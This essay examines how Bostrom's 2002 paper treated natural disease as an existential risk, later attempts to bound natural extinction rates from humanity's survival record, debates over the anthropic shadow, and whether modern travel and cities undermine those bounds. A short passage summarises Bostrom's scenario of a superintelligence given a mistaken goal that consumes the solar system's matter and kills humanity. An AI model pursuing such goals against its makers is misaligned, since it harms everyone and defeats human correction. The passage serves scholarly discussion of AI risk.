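# Natural pandemics in Bostrom's 2002 account of existential risk, and the comparison with AI

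## 2002: Natural disease in Bostrom's list of ways humanity could end

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a danger that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He ranked eleven kinds of sudden disaster he thought might cause human extinction, and natural disease came ninth. A genetically engineered pathogen came fifth, and a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in practically every field, came fourth. One general reason Bostrom gave for expecting the worst dangers to come from human activity was that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with the hazards of its own technology.

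Bostrom was at Yale when his paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. Few academics worked on existential risk, and he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly. In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) date its emergence to the last two decades and connect its first phase with transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people far beyond their present physical and mental limits. The fear of human extinction is much older. In Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, a worldwide plague and other disasters kill everyone but one man.

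### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom reached his definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population or all of humanity. Intensity is how badly the outcome hurts that group. He called a harm "endurable" if people can recover from it or cope with it, and "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. By comparison, a stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinner ozone layer is global but endurable.

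Bostrom did not count past epidemics as existential risks. He grouped influenza, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS with earthquakes and the two world wars, and called even the worst of these disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them determined the long-term fate of the species. His list includes natural disease only as a possible epidemic worse than any on record.

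Bostrom also measured risks by their probability, meaning the best estimate anyone could make with the knowledge of the day. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of it then, so he counted the test as the first man-made existential risk. It therefore takes little for something to count as a risk, and how likely each one is matters a great deal.

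Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper and not a bang. A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, people live on but never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a shriek, such a society arises but achieves only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost everything people value has gone. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk* offered an improved classification and kept the definition nearly unchanged.

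### The eleven bangs

Natural disease appears only among the bangs. The table uses Bostrom's order and names, but this report adds the sorting by origin, which follows from what he wrote under each entry.

| Rank | Bang | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Human-made |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Human-made |
| 3 | We live in a computer simulation and it gets shut down | Outside our world |
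| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Human-made |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Human-made |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | Human-made |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Either |
| 8 | Physics disasters, for example in particle accelerators | Human-made |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Natural |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Natural |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Human-made |

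Bostrom ranked the bangs "roughly" by his own estimate of how likely they were to cause extinction, but he cautioned against relying on the order, which he meant as a starting point for discussion. He gave no probability for any single entry. His only figure was for all four classes of existential risk together. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and he called this a subjective opinion. The list therefore doesn't show whether the fourth entry is twice as likely as the ninth or a thousand times as likely.

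Natural disease was ninth on Bostrom's list, but it ranked highest among the purely natural dangers. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and solar flares because he thought they were too unlikely to wipe out humanity.

### Superintelligence, engineered viruses and natural disease

The entry on superintelligence is a single paragraph. Bostrom writes that the makers of the first superintelligent system might by mistake give it goals that lead it to destroy humankind, and that its intellectual advantage might give it the power to do so. In his example, the makers wrongly turn a subgoal into the system's highest goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The scenario requires both the faulty goal and the overwhelming power, and in 2002 Bostrom could support them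 only with a thought experiment. In a footnote, he rated the chance of extermination in a conventional war with roughly human-level robots as extremely small. He also lists a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the wrong goals.

Bostrom's main fear about engineered pathogens was that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" would build a virus combining high mortality with long latency, the delay between infection and illness, during which carriers could spread it unnoticed. But he added that researchers can make a dangerous virus by accident, and cited an Australian experiment published in 2001. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), the researchers were looking for a way to control mouse populations when they inserted IL-4, a gene that modulates the immune response, into the mousepox virus, and the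 altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Bostrom gave its mortality as 100% in unvaccinated mice and 50% in vaccinated mice.

Mousepox does not harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and scientists suspected that the same change would make smallpox deadlier too. Bostrom concluded from the case that defence may not keep pace with offence, and he was especially troubled that the team had quickly published its method in the open literature. Lewis and colleagues describe the disagreement over publication. The Australian government thought it safer to warn other laboratories, since one of them might add such a gene to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Critics replied that facts about manipulating smallpox could only do harm. A different group at the same institution thought the result predictable and the experiment a mistake from the start, while some experts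 credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and with prompting work on smallpox drugs. The experiment established only that one inserted gene can make a pox virus far more lethal in mice and a vaccine less effective against it. Several more steps would be needed to get from that result to human extinction, and Bostrom did not claim to have shown them.

Bostrom gives natural disease two very short paragraphs. The first is a question: "What if AIDS was as contagious as the common cold?" In the second, he observes that travel, food trade and urban living have all grown dramatically, so a new disease can more easily reach a large fraction of the world's population in a short time. He names no candidate pathogen and gives no death rate. He also doesn't explain how a disease would go from infecting a large fraction of people to killing everyone, which it would have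 to do to count as a bang.

The two disease entries describe much the same organism. AIDS is slow to appear and, without treatment, was almost always fatal. If it were as contagious as a cold, it would closely resemble the latent, lethal virus of the fifth entry. The difference between the fifth and ninth entries seems to be the pathogen's origin. A person can deliberately try to build something with that combination of traits, whereas in nature it would have to arise by mutation and selection, which are not directed toward killing the host species. Bostrom did not say this explicitly. He did think that the same precautions, including disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine, would serve against both kinds of pandemic.

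### The argument from survival

Bostrom distinguished two ways of estimating existential risk. The direct way is to examine each possible disaster, judge how likely it is and add up the results. The indirect way is to reason from general facts about humanity's situation, with no need to guess how particular technologies will develop. The age of the species is a fact of that general kind, and it comes up in section 8.6 of the paper, where Bostrom weighs his evidence. His reasoning there runs roughly as follows:

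1. Natural causes have failed to wipe out the human species for hundreds of thousands of years.
2. It could therefore seem unlikely that they will do so in the next century or two.
3. Modern civilisation is doing things that have never happened on Earth before, and it is acquiring the capacity to do many more.
4. No long record of survival offers similar comfort about the products of advanced civilisation.
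5. So it is no surprise if the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries come from advanced civilisation itself.

Humanity's survival record is a reason to lower one's estimate of natural risk, but nothing similar lowers the estimate for human-made risk. That absence is not evidence of danger, since a new technology without a track record could be harmless. Showing that it is dangerous requires examining the technology itself. Bostrom writes that there is "no reason whatever not to think" that civilisation's products will be our undoing, which is much weaker than giving a reason to think so. He also put no number on the first two steps of the argument; later authors used the survival record to set upper limits on the yearly chance of extinction.

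Bostrom then cautioned that the record itself may suffer from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the introduction to his book on the subject, starts with a simpler case. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none. Survival may filter evidence in the same way. Suppose that natural disasters sterilise most Earth-like planets before intelligent life can develop. Any intelligent beings would still live on a planet that had escaped and would see a long, unbroken history behind them. They would see the same thing if disasters were rare, so they could not use that history to tell how common disasters are. A footnote in the 2002 paper adds that this holds only if there are enough Earth-like planets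 for some to be very likely to produce observers. If there were only a few, the existence of any observers would be evidence against frequent disasters.

Bostrom left open whether the survival record is evidence that natural disasters are rare. He asked what people ought to expect to see if such disasters were frequent, and suggested that perhaps they should expect to be "more primitive humans than we are". Frequent disasters would cut most histories short, so most observers would live early in their species' history. Finding oneself later than that would be some evidence that disasters are rare. Whether this inference works depends on which observers one should compare oneself with. This is known as the problem of the reference class, and Bostrom said that nobody had yet solved it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, has since argued that even if people could not have observed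 their own extinction, the fact that life has lasted so long is evidence that life-ending events are rare.

Bostrom based his 2002 claim that the most serious existential risks come from advanced civilisation on "direct considerations", meaning his individual judgements of nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, superintelligence and the other risks. Humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years made the conclusion look natural, but he declined to count it as proof. The low rank of natural disease therefore also has to rest on direct considerations, which for disease amount to one question and one paragraph about travel, food and cities.

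### Why AI allows no trial and error

The contrast with disease matters more earlier in the paper, where Bostrom explains why existential risks need different handling from ordinary ones. People learned to deal with epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents because these happened many times and enough people survived to do better next time. Attitudes and institutions grew out of that experience. This method fails for existential risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Someone has to foresee the danger and pay for prevention in advance. Bostrom doubted that institutions shaped by other hazards would manage this, or that people would sufficiently fear something they had never witnessed.

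In a footnote he allowed an exception for meteors, because smaller ones have struck the Earth and help researchers estimate the chance of a species-destroying impact. For most serious existential risks, he wrote, "there is no precedent". He did not say which group natural disease belongs to, but the logic puts it with meteors, because smaller pandemics yield data on how pathogens spread and kill. Superintelligence belongs with the risks that have no precedent. The entry in his list concerns the first such system anyone builds, and if that system has the wrong goals and enough power, nobody will be left to correct the second. This, more than being listed fourth while natural disease is ninth, makes AI a new kind of risk in his account.

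Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, before nanotechnology. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", and that a superintelligence that went well would reduce other dangers by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first, in his view, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He applied the same thinking to biology, where he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come sooner and biological weapons as late as possible. His advice depends on the assumption that nobody can avoid the dangers of superintelligence for good, and he said little about how much safer a later attempt might be.

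*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and lists countering new bioweapons among the things a well-aligned system could do. Bostrom's models now include the safety gained by waiting, and under many parameter settings the best strategy is to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But he counts only the interests of people already alive, whereas in 2002 he was concerned with the future of the species. In his simplest model, where success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, people alive today gain on average even if the chance that AI kills everyone is 97%.

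### Two tensions in the text

Bostrom's treatment of natural disease is not entirely consistent. The criticism below is based on the text, and he may have had answers that he did not write down.

In section 8.6, Bostrom supports his conclusion by listing the only significant existential risks that human activity does not cause: the shutdown of a simulation, the catch-all entries, an asteroid or comet impact, and attack by extraterrestrials. A footnote adds the possibility that technological progress stalls. He leaves out natural disease, although he had ranked it one place above asteroids. The omission may be a slip. He may have thought disease too improbable to be significant, but then he should have left out asteroids too, since he calls an impact "a very low probability risk" in the same sentence. Or he may have regarded a modern pandemic as partly humanity's own doing. This last explanation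 best fits an earlier passage, where he says that, apart from impacts, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, even though plague and smallpox had existed long before then.

The other tension is more serious, especially if that explanation is right. The survival record is supposed to make natural causes look unthreatening, yet every reason Bostrom gives for fearing natural disease is a modern condition that people created. For nearly all of those hundreds of thousands of years there were no large cities, long-distance food trade or aircraft, so humanity's survival is little evidence of how a new pathogen would fare in a world that has all three. The record is still evidence about whether something like a contagious AIDS is likely to evolve, because evolution has had all that time to produce one, but it is weaker evidence about how far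 such a disease would now spread. Modern conditions also include medicine, but Bostrom mentions better cures and vaccines only when discussing engineered agents. He did not address in 2002 whether the new protections outweigh the new routes of spread, and researchers have argued over it since.

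## 2008 to 2019: Turning the survival record into a number

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the argument from survival more firmly than he had in 2002. He wrote that, at first sight, any natural risk seemed unlikely to end humanity within the next hundred years, and that research on asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, earthquakes and gamma-ray bursts supports this view. But for new kinds of threat, he wrote, humanity's longevity "offers no strong prior grounds for confident optimism".

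Bostrom qualified this in his notes. In one, he conceded that observation selection effects weaken the argument "to some extent"; in 2002 he had left open whether they did. In another, he allowed that people who lived through past pandemics might reasonably have feared the end of the world, given how little they knew. He still gave no numerical estimate of how unlikely natural extinction is.

### From years survived to a yearly limit

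In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the yearly chance of extinction could be before humanity's survival so far became implausible. They could not measure the extinction rate directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. They also didn't want to add up known hazards, because any list might omit one that nobody has discovered. They worked at Oxford, in the zoology department and at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked.

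Their model has one unknown, the annual extinction rate μ, which they assume is constant. Fossil studies suggest that this is a good approximation for many groups of species. The chance of surviving for at least t years is e^(−μt). They use 200,000 years for t, roughly the age of the oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia. A species would have a 37% chance of lasting that long if μ were 1 in 200,000, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance if μ were 1 in 20,000.

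With t fixed, the same expression gives the likelihood of each value of μ, meaning how well that value predicts what actually happened. The authors compared every rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival to the present is almost certain. They then chose two main cutoffs:

- **One in ten.** Setting e^(−μt) = 1/10 gives μ = ln(10)/200,000 ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.
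- **One in a million.** Setting e^(−μt) = 1/1,000,000 gives μ = ln(10^6)/200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

Over a century, these rates come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. The paper gives the 0.1% limit with "modest confidence" and the 0.7% limit with "near certainty".

The probability that the true rate is above a limit depends partly on how plausible each rate was before looking at the record, so the cutoffs alone don't provide it. Someone who first treated all rates as equally plausible would have a 10% credence that μ exceeds 1 in 87,000, and a one-in-a-million credence that it exceeds 1 in 14,000. The record would be less reassuring to someone who was strongly convinced beforehand that the rate is high.

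The limits tighten as the record gets longer. The authors tried several starting points:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly limit, one-in-ten cutoff | Yearly limit, one-in-a-million cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
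| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Counting from the origin of the genus gives the lowest limits but is the least secure choice. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and the genus still survived. A disease could therefore have killed one species and spared its relatives without ending the genus's survival record.

Even the loosest of these limits is well below some published estimates of extinction risk. Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−200), which is effectively zero. Anyone who accepts the Stern figure for today therefore has to attribute more than nine-tenths of it to dangers that earlier humans did not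 face.

### What the limit covers

The limit applies to all natural causes of extinction combined, known and unknown, so the rate for disease alone could lie anywhere between zero and the limit. Because the calculation uses only the age of the species, it gives no reason to rank disease above or below asteroids. The limit is also not a best estimate of the total rate, since a rate of zero fits humanity's survival best. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 1 in 87,000 as the yearly chance that nature, let alone a natural pandemic, will wipe out humanity.

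If the extinction rate has varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. An average over 200,000 years is weak evidence about the latest century if conditions have changed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore restrict their result to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and acknowledge that modern travel may make disease an exception.

The limit on natural risk also gives Bostrom's contrast a threshold. Any human-made danger with a yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 14,000 is almost certainly greater than all the natural ones combined. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019) applies this test to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of those odds would make the risk for that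 year about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the threshold. However, the one in a thousand is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were his own impression of an unusually dangerous year. The paper acknowledges that its judgement of human-made risk relies far more on speculation than its limit on natural risk does.

### The anthropic shadow

By 2019 there was a literature on the problem that only survivors can examine the record. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's long survival would not rule out even disasters that sterilise the average cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the longer version of their paper, they tried to avoid this problem by using planets' formation times to limit how frequent such disasters could be.

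*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the effect. The shadow covers catastrophes so severe and so recent that nobody would be here to find their traces. For example, no geologist could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years. The paper concludes that the absence of such a crater does not show that such impacts are rare.

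They illustrated the bias with a simple model. Ćirković had presented an early form of it in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose that in each million years there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and stay inhabited. The other 50 have one, and people survive in five of them. That leaves 55 inhabited worlds, of which five, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the share of inhabited worlds where people find evidence of one.

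This factor is larger for deadlier events and has no upper limit. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and his co-authors wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They used this to challenge a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned in 1983 that cosmic rays with higher energies than any accelerator can reach have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and his co-authors replied that nobody would be around to notice if the cosmic rays had done so. The objection would damage Bostrom's argument from survival just as much, because it has the same form.

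Bostrom's 2002 paper oddly left natural disease out of its list of significant risks that human activity does not cause. The 2010 paper bears on this omission because he and his co-authors sort existential risks there into natural, human-made and "intermediate" ones, and they class new diseases as intermediate, as products of complex interactions between humanity and its environment. Their analysis concentrates on natural risks, so they never worked out how large the anthropic shadow would be for disease.

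### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the objection seriously enough to model it. They supposed that after *Homo sapiens* appears, it has to take a further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before anyone can study the species' past. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, taking it as given that humanity reached that step before going extinct. They tried four assumptions about the wait:

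1. The step happens by chance, with the same probability every year.
2. The step happens by chance but becomes more probable over time, for instance because the population grows.
3. Several chance steps have to happen one after another.
4. The step takes a fixed number of years, with no chance involved.

Under the first assumption, the correction is small. It has almost no effect if the step usually comes quickly. If the expected wait is much longer than 200,000 years, the likelihood approaches e^(−μt)(1 + μt). The factor (1 + μt) grows only linearly with μ, while e^(−μt) shrinks exponentially, so high rates remain very unlikely. Both limits loosen by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

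The reason is that a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose the step that produces observers takes a million years on average, but species typically die out after a thousand. Almost all of them die out before taking the step, and the few that succeed do so within about a thousand years, so their observers would look back on a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against a high extinction rate, even after allowing for the selection effect.

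The second and third assumptions work similarly if the acceleration is mild or the steps are few, but the corrections can exceed a factor of two. With three steps and a very long expected wait, the 1-in-87,000 limit loosens to about 1 in 30,000 and the 1-in-14,000 limit to about 1 in 9,400. The limits loosen further as the number of steps grows, because a long sequence is very unlikely to finish early.

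A fixed wait is the extreme case. If it lasts τ years, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after the wait count as evidence. With a wait of 190,000 years, 10,000 years remain, and the one-in-ten limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. If the wait lasts the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 for every value of μ, so the record contains no information about the extinction rate.

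Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find this assumption implausible, since nearly all biological and cultural change involves some luck. They imagine a world where the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 a year and observers take exactly 200,000 years to appear. Humanity's chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (the paper prints 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept some small chance that science develops early. They make the same objection to models with many steps. A model needs about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at their highest limit, and such a model gives observers less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within the first 10,000 years.

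They also offer archaeological evidence. Modern human behaviour, such as symbolic art and finely made tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of it in Africa go back 164,000 years. A gap of more than 100,000 years between populations of one species is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable. It is weaker evidence that people could have developed science within their first 10,000 years, because dating fossils takes far more knowledge than making art.

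### Checking against other species

The extinction record of other mammals is much less exposed to the selection effect, because whether an ancient mammal died out has little to do with whether humans are here to study it. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a chance of about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. Most of the others they cite are several times lower. Humans might be expected to do better than a typical mammal, since they are numerous and widespread and eat almost anything.

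The survival times of humanity's closest relatives also fit the limits. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median survival time for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the hominin figures may overstate the risk of extinction from natural causes.

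Both limits based on 200,000 years are well above these rates. The 1-in-870,000 limit based on the whole genus is closer to them, and the highest mammal estimate exceeds it. That estimate is for individual species, which is another reason not to rely on the two-million-year record when estimating the risk to one species.

The paper also covers how often major catastrophes occur. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years. There have been five great mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or 18 counting lesser ones, which is one every 30 million years. By one recent estimate, supervolcanoes erupt more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material every 17,000 years, far too often for each eruption to cause human extinction under the 1-in-87,000 limit.

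The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago suggests that most such eruptions would not wipe out humanity. Ćirković and his co-authors had called Toba perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, citing a hypothesis that it cut the human population to about 1,000. The 2019 paper cites later evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes show no population crash at the time. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, we would expect to see more damage to other species.

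There is no comparable check for disease. The list of catastrophes covers only hazards with credible frequency estimates, and pandemics are not among them. The mammal and hominin extinction rates would include any extinctions caused by disease, but do not count these separately.

### Does the shadow exist?

Thomas, who argued in a 2024 paper that long survival is good evidence of low risk, also found a specific error in the 2019 correction. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors took it as given that humanity had survived long enough to produce observers, and asked only what the rest of the record adds. This left out the evidence about μ that comes from surviving that long.

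The omission is easiest to see with a fixed wait. The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−μτ), and the chance of surviving the years since is e^(−μ(t−τ)). The 2019 correction keeps only the second. Multiplying the two gives e^(−μt), the original formula. For the other models, Thomas writes the full likelihood as e^(−μt) times the probability that a species of humanity's present age has produced observers. That probability does not depend on μ, so it cancels when one compares extinction rates. The limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 therefore need no correction, whether or not a fixed wait is plausible.

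Thomas illustrates this with a Martian whose existence does not depend on anything that happens on Earth. If she learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years, she can clearly count this as evidence that their extinction rate is low. A human scientist has the same facts and also knows "I am one of the humans", but Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of μ.

He explains the 5.5-fold bias in a similar way. If the chance of an eruption in each period is one half, survivors will tend to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11, but it doesn't follow that someone who finds this frequency should multiply it by 5.5. Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 periods. Exactly one eruption will occur about 39% of the time if the true chance per period is 1 in 11, and about 0.5% of the time if it is one half. The 10% chance of surviving that eruption is the same in both cases,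 so it doesn't affect the comparison. The record therefore supports the lower rate about 70 times more strongly, and the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one here.

Toby Crisford had made an earlier version of the objection in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and Jessica Taylor had reached a similar conclusion in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, using the Cold War as an example. She supposed that the chance of extinction in such a conflict was either 99% or 10%, with both equally plausible beforehand. Defenders of the anthropic shadow would say that survivors learn nothing about which it was. Taylor applied the two standard theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers in their universe. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to universes with more observers.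 Both lead to odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk.

The two theories do not always agree. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden considered two inhabited planets that both face either a high or a low risk. After one period of survival, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of high risk from 50% to about 36%, while the self-sampling assumption lowers it only to about 38%. Finnveden doubted that any significant shadow was real. Another participant, Trammell, replied that the difference comes from the doomsday argument, a separate argument that people should expect fewer humans after them than they otherwise would. That argument remains contested. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) defends a likelihood that shrinks as the total number of humans grows, but others reject it. Since a high extinction rate means fewer humans in total, accepting this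 likelihood would raise estimates of μ for reasons unrelated to missing craters.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the anthropic shadow. He thinks it hides natural risk and that, in most plausible cases, the Earth will stay habitable for only a tenth to a hundredth as long as it otherwise would, which he estimates is still at least millions of years. He worries most that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

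## 2017 to 2026: Does the survival record cover modern pandemics?

The limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 hold only for dangers that have not grown since early humans faced them, so they may not apply to disease. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, objected that earlier analysts had inferred too quickly from the near absence of enormous natural pandemics in the historical record that such pandemics are rare. The record suffers from selection biases, and the risk changes as its causes change. He concluded that the probability is more uncertain than others had thought, not that it is high. He was also writing about pandemics that kill tens to hundreds of millions of people, which is far short of human extinction.

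### Isolated bands and a connected world

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) extended the objection to extinction. Crediting Manheim with the point, Baum argued that for most of human history, a catastrophic pathogen might have killed one isolated group without spreading further or leaving a clear archaeological trace, whereas the same pathogen could now spread around the world. He concluded that humanity's long survival is compatible even with a high present-day probability of extinction from natural pandemics.

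To see how this could be true, suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathogen able to kill everyone it reaches evolves once every 2,000 years, and that when people lived in scattered bands, it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching all of them. The extinction rate would have been 1 in 2 million a year, and humanity would have had a 90% chance of surviving for 200,000 years. If air travel and cities have raised the chance of reaching everyone to 1 in 2, the extinction rate today is 1 in 4,000 a year. The survival record limits only the product of how often such pathogens evolve and how likely they were to reach everyone, so it cannot rule out that they evolved often but had a low chance of reaching everyone. But it gives no reason to believe that they did. If such pathogens left no trace, archaeologists cannot confirm that they existed.

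The survival record is weaker evidence if we count only the years in which people lived somewhat as they do now. Gavi's *Future pandemics will have the same human causes as ancient outbreaks* traces humanity's first major disease transition to the start of farming roughly 12,000 years ago, when people settled beside their livestock and animal diseases could evolve into human ones. Counting 12,000 years instead of 200,000 raises the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 5,200. Counting only from 1492, when regular contact between the hemispheres began, raises it to about 1 in 230, which rules out very little. Even 1492 may be too early, because steamships and frequent mass voyages later made it much easier for infections to cross oceans.

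Human activity also affects how often new diseases appear. Many pandemics begin when a pathogen jumps from an animal to a person, and Baum notes that a larger population has more points of contact with wildlife. New diseases can also emerge on factory farms. A pathogen that evolves there is natural in the sense that nobody designed it, but early humans had nothing comparable to these farms.

There is some direct evidence against a constant rate, at least for influenza. Hill, Tildesley and House (2017), in *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence*, used the gaps between flu pandemics since 1700 to compare a model in which a new pandemic is equally likely at any time with one in which its likelihood depends on how long ago the last one began. The second model fitted better under eight of nine sets of assumptions, though the data are few. This matters more for forecasting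 the next pandemic than for the survival record, because ups and downs over decades would average out over 200,000 years, although a lasting rise in the last few centuries would not.

### How much would modern conditions have to add?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues knew of Manheim's objection and replied to it. If natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14 under the 1-in-14,000 limit, or by at least 870 under their strictest limit of 1 in 870,000. More generally, if the present risk is more than twice the natural limit, more than half of it must come from changes people have made, and the researchers would call that part human-made.

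The arithmetic is correct, but a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is an easy claim to argue against, since it comes to nearly 10% a century. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 a year, which would still be alarming, the factors fall to 1.4 and 87. These factors are minimums, though, because the limits cover all natural hazards together. The original risk from disease alone was probably lower, so modern conditions would have had to multiply it by more.

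Whether a factor of 14 or 87 is plausible is a question about epidemiology that the calculation cannot settle. In the invented example above, contact between the bands was enough to raise the risk 500-fold. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors have shown how much modern conditions would need to raise the risk, but not that the real increase is smaller.

The second half of their reply, that most of a large risk would be human-made, depends partly on how risks are classified. Baum accepts much the same facts and suggests that researchers could drop the distinction between natural and human-made risk. Bostrom's ninth entry was for naturally occurring disease in a world of air travel and big cities, so relabelling the effect of cities as human-made does not reduce the risk that entry describes. The relabelling does protect the narrower claim that nature alone is unlikely to end humanity.

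Modern conditions have also made people safer. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a critique of published risk estimates, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) points out that quarantines and similar measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and that scientists developed a vaccine during the pandemic. International travel complicated the response to a small outbreak of Andes hantavirus in 2026, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Manage Pandemic Risk*, but health workers followed the contacts for 42 days and found no further cases. Thirteen people had caught the virus and three had died when the World Health Organization declared the outbreak over on 2 July. The virus spreads poorly between people, so the outbreak was not a severe test of modern protections. Neither Baum nor Snyder-Beattie and his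 co-authors calculated whether the new protections outweigh the new dangers.

### The collapse of civilisation

Baum's objection is strongest for a disaster that leaves survivors. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, and the present global one is far younger. A pandemic that kept too many people from work might stop food deliveries to cities. Hunter-gatherers didn't depend on such deliveries, so their survival for 200,000 years is almost no evidence about that danger. Baum also considers a disease that leaves many survivors with lasting brain damage, and one that interrupts a future programme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise quickly during the pandemic.

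In Bostrom's terms, a collapse without recovery would be a crunch, not a bang. Baum reports that Bostrom and Toby Ord, one of the 2019 paper's authors, expect survivors to rebuild in most cases, but says his own earlier analysis was less optimistic. Ord observes, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, that bubonic plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people in some regions, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. These losses were regional and hit farming societies, so they are weak evidence of how an economy where few people grow their own food would cope with losing that share of its people everywhere at once.

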